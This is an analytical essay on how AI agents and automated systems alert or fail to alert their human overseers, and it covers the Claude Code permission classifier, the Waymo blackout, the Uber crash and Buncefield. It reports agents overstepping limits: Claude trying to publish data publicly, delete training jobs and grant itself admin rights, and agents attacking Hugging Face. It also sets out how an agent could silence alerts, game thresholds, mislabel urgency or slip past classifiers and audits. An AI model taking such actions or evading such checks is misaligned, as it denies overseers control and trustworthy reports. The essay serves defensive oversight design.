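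### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It divided them into turns, each of which begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks something or the user interrupts. As goals became more complex, Claude asked for clarification and users interrupted more often, but Claude's rate rose faster. For the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to figures from the study reproduced by the software vendor Cosmic.

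The study also sorted the reasons for stopping. These are the five most common on each side.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
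| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude's five reasons for stopping account for 92% of its stops, and none is specifically a report of danger or a mistake. Most concern how the user wants the work done. Requests for credentials resemble the locked-folder problem that Chen and colleagues set their agents, and requests for approval come closest to escalating a risky action. An agent could ask many such questions and still not report a deleted file, so the 16.4% is weak evidence about the alerts that matter most for safety.

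Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it stops. The data include the number of stops but not whether each one was warranted. Claude also sorted the stops by reason, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions. If Claude misunderstood why it had stopped, the table would contain the same error.

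User interruptions offer a partial check on whether Claude asks for help when it should. If the 32% share of interruptions that supplied context or a correction also holds for complex goals, users stepped in for that reason in about 2.3% of complex turns. Claude should have asked in some of these cases, but in others it may have had no way of knowing that anything was missing. The figure leaves out mistakes that users didn't notice while Claude was working.

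What users notice depends on how they supervise, which changes with practice. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 do so in over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. The product's default settings also steered new users towards approving each step, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

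Once users stop approving individual actions, they depend more on Claude's own decision to ask. This matters little in a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people will watch a screen for that long, so they may learn of a danger that arises during the turn only if Claude reports it.

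Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models also seem to supervise them less on harder tasks. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

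In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, making them 13 times as likely to turn down a plan as a single action.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The plan figure gives this some support, because it rules out the simplest alternative, that users trust Claude's judgement about everything. Users would also have more reason to read a plan carefully, since it comes before the work starts and describes something they care about. Permission prompts arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, and each shows a command whose effect may be hard to judge. Students in the simulated chemical plant kept checking unreliable alarms when checking was quick and they had time, and reading a plan may be closer to that situation.

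But plans may deserve rejection more often than commands. A user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. If 39% of plans missed what the user wanted and 3% of commands were unwanted, both rejection rates could be right. As with doctors' overrides of allergy and kidney alerts, the rate alone does not show whether people are deciding well.

The decisions that matter most also barely affect the approval rate. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, users who refused every dangerous prompt and users who refused none would differ in overall approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. To tell these groups apart, somebody has to know which prompts were dangerous, as the vendor did in the study of 1,053 paid testers.

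The 97% covers only the prompts that users have not already turned off, and many users have arranged to see fewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. About 43% of users had a rule covering anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command, and another 5% allowed every command outright. These rules stay in force until somebody removes them, unlike a shelved refinery alarm, which returns when its timer runs out. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

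Anthropic also compared harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode, where a classifier, rather than the user, checks actions. The sessions were from May and June 2026 and had been flagged for review by Anthropic's safety systems. A model graded how harmful the actions in them were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

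This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be working on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's rate would look lower even if the damage were equal in both. A manual session can also include commands that are allowed automatically under a user's rule, so some of the harmful actions may never have produced a prompt.

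### Actions that should have waited for a person

An operator can tell an agent to ask before it does certain things, but the instruction works only if it is still in the agent's context and the agent recognises that it applies. Three incidents inside Anthropic come close to showing how this might fail. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped AI training jobs on hundreds of GPUs (specialised chips). When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control.

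Anthropic says its classifier blocked all three actions, and Claude then either found a safer way or checked with the user. Anthropic also says nobody had told Claude to ask first, so these are cases of an agent exceeding its task and only indirect evidence of how well agents obey an instruction to ask. The attempted publication shows how a usage log can mislead. It ended with Claude asking the user what to do next, which could look like good judgement if the log did not record the classifier's block.

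METR (2026) catalogues incidents in which agents misbehaved and rates each on how far the agent knowingly exceeded the user's intended limits and on what it did to avoid detection. An agent that ignored an instruction to ask a human first could receive the same scores as one that never received such an instruction, but the first needs a barrier it cannot bypass, while the second may only need clearer instructions. Incident reports could distinguish these cases by quoting any such instruction and stating whether it was still in the model's context when the agent acted.

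### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car asks remote staff to confirm that it can cross safely and waits until they answer.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that lights began failing around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above usual, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stayed at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the city's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a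 fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to mistake stops for cars.

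Not all of these stops came from requests to cross a dark junction. According to Waymo, they include cars held up by congestion, other drivers or a stationary vehicle ahead. The company adds that without an expert review of a particular stop, nobody can say for certain whether the car needed remote help. The 1,593 stops therefore measure disruption, and the number of needless requests remains unknown. Many crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted the following week, says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

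#### How a small excess becomes a long delay

As a hypothetical example, suppose requests exceed capacity by only a fifth, with 24 arriving each minute and staff able to answer 20. The backlog grows by 4 a minute, so after half an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 6 minutes to reach the front. Delays on a road can also lead to more requests, because a car waiting in a traffic lane holds up other cars, some of which may then need help too.

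Each request may have been reasonable on its own. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. A small fleet that met an occasional broken traffic light would rarely send many requests at once, but the blackout affected hundreds of cars at the same time. Each request now delayed the others, yet the cars' threshold for sending one had not risen.

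Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that poor handling of the queue may have made matters worse. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking one another, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately. Smart Cities Dive quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, as calling the failure "entirely foreseeable".

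#### The city's account and the changes

The city's emergency dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and in at least one case spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In its filing, which predates the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo said only that it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand.

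The two accounts differ more on how much the event matters than on what happened. Waymo told the state commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current proceeding. At the city's hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised, and one acknowledged, either there or to KTVU, that "we did not perform well" in the outage.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context and reduces requests. This also removes a human check, so a car that no longer requests help at dark junctions will not request it at the rare junction where a person would have told it to wait. SFCTA lists further measures, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.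 At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would increase its capacity, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how large a surge it could now handle.

The blackout also shows that an agent cannot always wait safely for an answer. Waiting is safe for an agent that has paused before editing a file, but not for a car in a traffic lane or an agent that has taken a service offline and needs permission to restart it.

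### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator on board to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds before the crash from the car's data.

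| Seconds before impact | What the system concluded | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, not in the car's path | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane; it planned to steer around it | None |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it was no longer possible | None |
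| 0.2 | A collision was still imminent; the car began to slow gradually | A sound |

The system detected the woman in good time but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not use her movement across the road to predict her path. It also treated unknown objects as stationary.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called "action suppression". It held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, to allow time for it to verify the hazard or for the operator to take over. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false detections could make the car brake or swerve violently. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and slowed gently. The operator took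 hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which occurred at 39 miles per hour.

Uber's concern was reasonable for braking, since a sudden stop can cause a crash. But a needless warning sound does much less harm than needless emergency braking, so it should take less evidence to trigger. Uber's design applied the same delay to both. The car did sound an early warning before leaving the area it had mapped, so the operator received more notice of a routine handover than of a person in the road.

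Removing the delay would probably not have been enough. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer prevent the collision within its permitted braking, and an alert would have left the operator very little time to act. A useful alert had to come earlier, perhaps when the system repeatedly reclassified an object ahead. Operators could tolerate such a rule only if the system seldom did the same with harmless objects. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, better perception would have helped more than a better alert, because the old system's alerts relied on the same faulty perception as its driving.

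The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. The investigators also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Her reliance on the car's silence is what one would expect from the laboratory experiments, although her job was to watch the road whether or not the car made a sound.

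Whenever Uber's system was driving, the company also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking, without fully replacing them. This removed a warning that did not depend on Uber's software. After the crash, Uber made both Volvo features available again, put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove.

### How people learned of the Hugging Face attack

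None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 sent an alert that reached a person. Wijk and colleagues found only a handful that considered telling anyone. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents sometimes asked one another what was allowed. When one proposed using compromised access to contact a real person, another vetoed the idea as "social engineering", and the first agent complied. The proposed message may not have been a warning, but the exchange shows agents referring a decision to other agents that had no authority to make it.

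OpenAI's technical report describes the other ways people learned of the trouble. The first two alerts in the table concern an earlier group of agents, which had broken into Artifactory, the internal software store that agents later used to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What alerted people | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that it did not need to stop |
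| 5 July | A monitoring system raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made Artifactory unavailable | Staff found the break-in, took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems | Staff investigated and linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the main attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access six days before OpenAI noticed anything. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

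The most instructive alert, on 27 June, came from a tool that monitored network traffic and did not rely on the agents' honesty. The people who received it correctly identified the source but let the run continue. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' message board, and acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Honest reports from the agents might have explained what the network traffic meant, but someone would still have had to decide that it was serious enough to stop the evaluation.

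### Failures that leave no record

Over-alerting is usually easier to notice than under-alerting. Waymo's requests produced a queue, stationary cars and angry phone calls, and the state already required the company to count long stops. Under-alerting leaves nothing to count until some other event exposes it. A death exposed it in Tempe, and an outage followed by suspicious activity on the company's own network exposed it at OpenAI. If the woman in Tempe had crossed a few seconds earlier, the car would have made the same classification errors, and there would probably have been no investigation.

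Incident records overrepresent silent failures that cause visible harm. Like industrial accident reports, they can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often. Reported incidents could fall because agents are behaving better or because people are noticing fewer failures, and an operator who looks harder will find more.

Records also help only if someone reviews them. Cameras in Uber's cars filmed the operators, and the video from the fatal trip shows the operator looking away from the road for long periods throughout. The NTSB found that Uber could have used such recordings to check whether operators followed its rules but rarely did.

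Operators can estimate how many dangers an agent failed to report by comparing two independent checks of its work. Suppose reviewers examine the agent's completed tasks and find 40 unreported dangers, users separately complain about 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The reviewers found 12 of the users' 30, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the unreported dangers, there were about 100, and about 42 of those are on neither list.

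The estimate assumes that a danger missed by one check is no more likely to be missed by the other. This is doubtful, because a well-hidden failure is hard for everyone to find. For instance, if reviewers and users both rely on the agent's summary of its work, they will tend to miss the same failures. The two lists will then overlap more than they would if the checks were independent, and the estimated total will be too low.

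## Alert paths the agent does not control

An independent alert path warns supervisors of trouble through alerts that the agent cannot trigger, silence or reword. Adding a second alert path helps little if it relies on the agent's own account of events. Few real paths fit the definition completely, because an alert depends on five things and an agent may influence any of them.

| Part of the path | When it is independent | An example of dependence |
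|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The evidence comes from a source that the agent cannot alter | Uber's car, whose alerts relied on the same perception as its driving |
| Decision rule | Other people or another system decide what counts as trouble | An agent that estimates its own chance of success |
| Power to silence | The agent cannot switch the alert off or change its threshold | An agent that can edit the $100 limit on expense claims |
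| Delivery route | The message does not pass through the agent | An agent that writes the only daily report |
| Recipient | The message reaches a person who can stop the work | The message board where one of the Hugging Face attackers posted its call for containment |

The network monitor that alerted OpenAI's staff on 27 June 2026 nearly met the definition, because it worked without the agents' cooperation. An agent could still trigger such a monitor on purpose, and could overwhelm the people watching it with repeated alerts. An alert path's independence from the agent also does not improve the judgement of the people who receive the alert. In this case, the staff let the evaluation continue.

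### Separate safety systems and the Buncefield explosion

Process plants have long kept the equipment that runs the plant separate from the equipment that protects it. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for such protection, a safety system has its own sensors, a computer to determine when to act, and valves or switches to bring the plant to a safe state. This separation is meant to stop a single fault from both creating a danger and disabling the protection against it. One clause of the standard covers preventing "common cause, common mode and dependent failures", meaning failures that affect several components at once or spread from one to another.

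A safety system can be separate from the control system without having its own cabinet. The 61508 Association (2023), a functional-safety group, notes that older safety systems typically had no connection to the control system, while integrated ones are increasingly common. Integrated systems rely on separate processors and on differences in hardware and software. Engineers then have to analyse the design to establish independence, which is harder than checking that no cable connects the two systems.

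Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England had two layers of protection. A gauge showed staff the petrol level and could sound three alarms at successive heights. An independent switch above those heights was designed to sound its own alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. *Buncefield*, an account by Britain's major-hazard regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes how both failed on 11 December 2005.

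At 03:05 the gauge stuck while the tank was still filling. All three alarms depended on its reading, so none could sound. The switch also failed, and petrol began to spill from the tank's roof at 05:37. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed a cloud of vapour and told staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 06:01. The alarm started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then over 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

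The switch had a lever that let technicians test it, and a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Technicians tested the switch periodically, but the procedure could leave it disabled. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned other depots about the same fault.

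The sticking gauge and the missing padlock were faults in two separate layers of equipment, but one contractor had maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same managers oversaw both without a working system for recording faults. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. In 2004, the depot had kept using the tank for about three months after learning that its previous switch did not work. The Competent Authority points out that each layer's unreliability made the depot more dependent on the other layer. Courts later convicted five companies, which paid almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

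A company that has one team maintain both an agent and its monitor could create the same kind of dependence, because a team that is short of time may neglect both.

### When two channels miss the same danger

Suppose two alert channels each miss 20% of dangers. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the approximation

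joint miss rate = βq + ((1 − β)q)²,

where q is the miss rate of each channel and β is the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause. If β is a quarter, shared causes defeat both channels in 5% of cases. Separate causes defeat each channel in another 15%, and coincide in 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. The joint miss rate is then about 7%, nearly twice the figure for independent channels.

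| Share of failures with a common cause | Missed by both of two channels | Missed by all of three channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 11% | 10.1% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

Adding a third channel cuts missed alerts by four fifths if the channels fail independently, but by less than a tenth if half of the failures have a common cause. In the second case, an operator would do better to replace one channel with something different than to add another of the same kind.

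Measuring β requires a count of the dangers that both channels missed. Anthropic's comparison of its classifier with human testers allows a rough check. If their misses had been independent, about 100 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have gotten past both, but 110 did. Some commands evidently misled both the people and the language model, though the overlap was modest.

### A classifier that ignores the agent's explanations

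A separate classifier can address both distortions by stopping some dangerous actions the agent would not have asked about and replacing many of the approval prompts that tire people out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design the company introduced in March 2026.

Claude can read and search files without going through the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project this way, because version control lets people review and undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier first. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved, for example by claiming that the user had already implicitly approved it. Anthropic also removes the output of the agent's tools, because an outsider might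 have planted instructions there.

The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning in writing. Anthropic measured how the second review changed the results.

| | Quick decision only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from employees' work) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
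| Overeager actions missed (52 from real sessions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, Claude tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The second look removes about 95% of the needless blocks, but it more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. At these rates, the day of 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, would produce about 8 justified blocks and 4 needless ones. Two thirds of the blocks would therefore be justified, while only 26% of Policy B's alerts were real.

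The 17% figure rests on 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Each example was an action that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so the sample omits dangers that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

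A block does not immediately alert anyone. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and alerts the user, or ends the session if no user is available. If 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked, 20 needless blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so needless alerts should be rare. But if an agent attempts something dangerous, is blocked and then behaves well, the user may never find out. An operator who wants to know about attempts as well as damage has to review the blocks.

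#### An independent test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was uncertain. The agents took 253 actions that changed files or systems. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

Part of the problem was that edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions, never reached the classifier. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, on tasks that involved cleaning up leftover resources. When the usual command was unavailable, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state, which could have the same effect. Even among the 160 actions it evaluated, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

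Ji and colleagues made their tasks ambiguous on purpose, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work. Anthropic's 17% is an equally poor guide to tasks where the user's instructions are ambiguous, which are also the ones where a supervisor would most want the agent to ask.

#### Later changes

The test by Ji and colleagues dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. It now receives some facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

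Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after the changes by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the examples Anthropic worked on, although the attacks were much more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted.

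In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned, the company Trajectory Labs tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded when the same models ran without any permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the result.

Giving the classifier more facts about the environment improves its decisions but makes it slightly less independent of the agent. The state of a repository, for example, is partly the agent's own work, so a classifier that uses it relies on some evidence the agent helped produce.

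#### Weaknesses shared by similar models

The March version of the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same developer as the agent. Models with similar training may misread a situation in the same way. An operator therefore needs to know how often the classifier misses a danger in cases where the agent's judgement has already failed.

The 17% figure measures roughly that, because Claude had actually attempted all 52 overeager actions. The simulated leaks did not come from an agent's mistakes in real work, and the classifier missed them only a third as often. Shared weaknesses could explain part of this difference, but leaks may also be easier to recognise than actions that slightly exceed a user's permission. Testing classifiers from several developers on the same 52 actions would help distinguish these explanations.

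A second model also adds cost and delay, because it must process every action that reaches it. Anthropic limits both by settling most cases with the quick decision, and since August 2026 it has covered the cost for users on its individual and team plans.

### Random audits and planted errors

An auditor who picks actions at random does not need anyone to raise an alert. Suppose again that 10 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are bad and that the auditor checks 50. Each bad action has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 10 are left out is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the auditor finds at least one on about 40% of days.

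It would take about 260 checks in a single day to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad action. Fifty checks a day for six days would give nearly the same chance, if the agent's error rate stays the same. Those 300 checks would find about three bad actions, enough for a rough estimate of how many dangers the agent leaves unreported. Audits are much less likely to catch rare disasters. If only one of the 1,000 actions is bad, 50 checks have a 5% chance of finding it, and the harm may already have happened by then.

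The other objection is time, since 50 checks at ten minutes each take more than eight hours. Auditors can use that time better by concentrating on irreversible actions. If 100 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible and 8 of the 10 bad ones are among them, checking 50 of those 100 finds at least one bad action more than 99% of the time. This works only if the auditor sorts the actions by the tools they use or the systems they affect. If the agent sorted them, it could move its mistakes out of the group that auditors check.

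The auditor also needs raw logs of the agent's actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, proposes comparing these logs with the agent's summaries, which would expose an agent whose account differs from what it did. The paper also proposes "canaries", which are planted cases with known answers. Some test the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file. An honest agent reports that the file is missing. Others are errors planted in the agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. A supervisor who misses several could take a break, move to other work or receive more training.

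Planted errors use up some of the attention they are meant to protect. If 1 approval prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the operator plants a dangerous-looking test in every 100, ten of every eleven prompts that look dangerous will be tests. Supervisors might become more careful because dangerous prompts seem less rare. They might also start to assume that any alarming prompt is a test, as some of Anthropic's paid testers may have done.

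Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the supervisor's behaviour. Warning signs would include reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and a reviewer no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. A separate "guardian agent" could watch for these signs and warn the supervisor. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may try to improve the measurement rather than their reviewing. A supervisor whose employer times each review could leave a prompt open for longer without reading it. A guardian agent would also add its own alerts and might share weaknesses with the agent it watches.

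The paper also proposes that the agent stop for explicit verification before a consequential step, and that supervisors might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. These measures could reduce hurried approvals, but they would delay every decision they cover. The paper argues from research in other fields and does not test the proposals on people supervising agents. It claims that breaks, rotations, planted errors and audits still work when a supervisor's judgement has declined. This is plausible, but an audit would still work only if someone other than that supervisor carried it out.

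### Alarms for missing signals

In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took a lack of alarms to mean that the grid was stable, but the alarm software had stopped. A heartbeat guards against this kind of under-alerting. The alarm system sends a regular signal to show that it is working, and a separate monitor raises an alarm if the signal stops. The signal should travel the same route as a real alert, all the way to the operators. FirstEnergy's failing servers paged the computer staff, but the operators took more than an hour to realise that their alarms had stopped. A test message that had to appear on the operators' screens every five minutes would have revealed the failure sooner.

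A simple heartbeat would not have helped at Buncefield, because the gauge kept supplying a reading. But that reading should have risen as petrol flowed into the tank, and an alarm for an unexpectedly static level could have sounded well before the spill, which began two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. The Competent Authority writes that later versions of the gauge system offered such an alarm. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reports that the depot's system already had a function for comparing intended and actual movements, but that staff had apparently not set it up correctly for tank 912. The accounts differ on what the depot had installed, but in both, nobody received a warning.

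Operators of AI agents can also specify what evidence normal work should leave. If an agent reports a successful test, the test system should contain a matching entry, and a payment should produce a receipt from the bank. If the evidence does not arrive in time, an outside monitor alerts the supervisor. This applies the result from the persuasion models in which the supervisor steps in unless the agent provides proof of safety.

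Such monitors can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 agents each send a heartbeat every five minutes, or 28,800 a day, and 1 in 1,000 goes missing for a harmless reason. The monitor will raise about 29 false alarms a day. If it waits until an agent misses two in a row, and the losses are independent, false alarms fall to about one every five weeks, but every real failure takes another five minutes to detect. But a network fault could interrupt all 100 agents at once, so the monitor should combine their alarms into a single message.

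A heartbeat has little value against a dishonest agent. It can confirm that the agent is running and that messages still get through, but the agent may be concealing a danger.

### Watching the number of alerts

A separate system can count an agent's alerts and warn somebody when the number is unusually high or low. In the 1,000-action example, Policy B sends about 27 alerts a day. If alerts arise independently, it will send between 12 and 42 on nearly every ordinary day. A day with 108 alerts, or with none, would stand out at once.

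Counting alerts would not detect selective silence. If the agent suppressed all seven of its genuine alerts but sent the 20 needless ones as usual, the total would stay within the normal range. Counting detects floods and complete silence, but finding out which dangers the agent omits still requires audits or planted tests.

A warning about alert volume should go to someone other than the overloaded supervisor, or it will join the same queue. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends monitoring the number of pending approval requests. A growing queue may mean too few reviewers or a surge in requests, so this measure can reveal trouble even when the agent is behaving normally.

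### Control over thresholds

An agent that can change its own alert rules can alert its supervisors too rarely without suppressing any individual alert. For the same reason, refineries and other plants let people change alarm limits only through a recorded procedure. The gauge system at the Buncefield fuel depot had security controls that could have restricted such changes, but they were set to let everyone in the control room alter the limits. The investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident.

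AWS recommends that people sort an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it may take while notifying an operator, and those that must wait for approval. A gateway outside the agent then enforces these rules by checking each action. AWS sells the gateway and gives no results for it, but the design has a clear advantage over relying on instructions, because the gateway still checks the actions of an agent that misreads or ignores an instruction to ask first.

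Claude Code has some protections of this kind. Auto mode's default rules require the classifier to block attempts to disable logging or change the agent's permission settings. Auto mode also suspends the broad exceptions that many users have written, such as permission to run any Python program, and keeps the narrower ones. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings files cannot turn off permission checks. If one of them contains an instruction to do so, the session starts in manual mode. This matters because the files are in the project the agent is working on and may have come from a stranger.

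Requiring a person to approve every change causes delay. If approval takes a week, staff who need a small exception today may ask for a broad one to avoid asking again. A time limit on exceptions, like the timer on a shelved refinery alarm, would reduce the damage from such requests.

### Room for urgent alerts

Over-alerting does most harm when an urgent message waits behind routine ones, as San Francisco's dispatchers discovered on Waymo's hotline. In the earlier example of an overloaded service, 24 requests arrived each minute and staff could answer 20, so after half an hour a new request waited 6 minutes. Reserving some staff for urgent alerts prevents them from getting stuck behind routine ones.

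Suppose one of the 24 requests that arrive each minute is urgent, and the service sets aside a tenth of its staff for urgent requests. Those staff can answer two requests a minute, so urgent requests get an almost immediate reply. The remaining staff can answer only 18 of the other 23 requests each minute. After half an hour, 150 routine requests are waiting instead of 120, and a new one waits more than 8 minutes for a reply.

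A large team could get much the same result as reserving staff by moving urgent requests to the front of a shared queue, since someone is always about to become free. Reserved staff matter more in small teams with long reviews. If the only supervisor is an hour into checking a complicated plan, an urgent request may wait a long time even at the front of the queue. Here AWS recommends time limits, after which the request passes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. That default has to suit the task, since stopping is not always safe.

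An agent that decides which requests are urgent could fill the places reserved for them with trivial ones or label a real danger as routine. A fixed rule based on the type of action is harder to abuse, although it will misjudge unusual cases.

### Reports from outside

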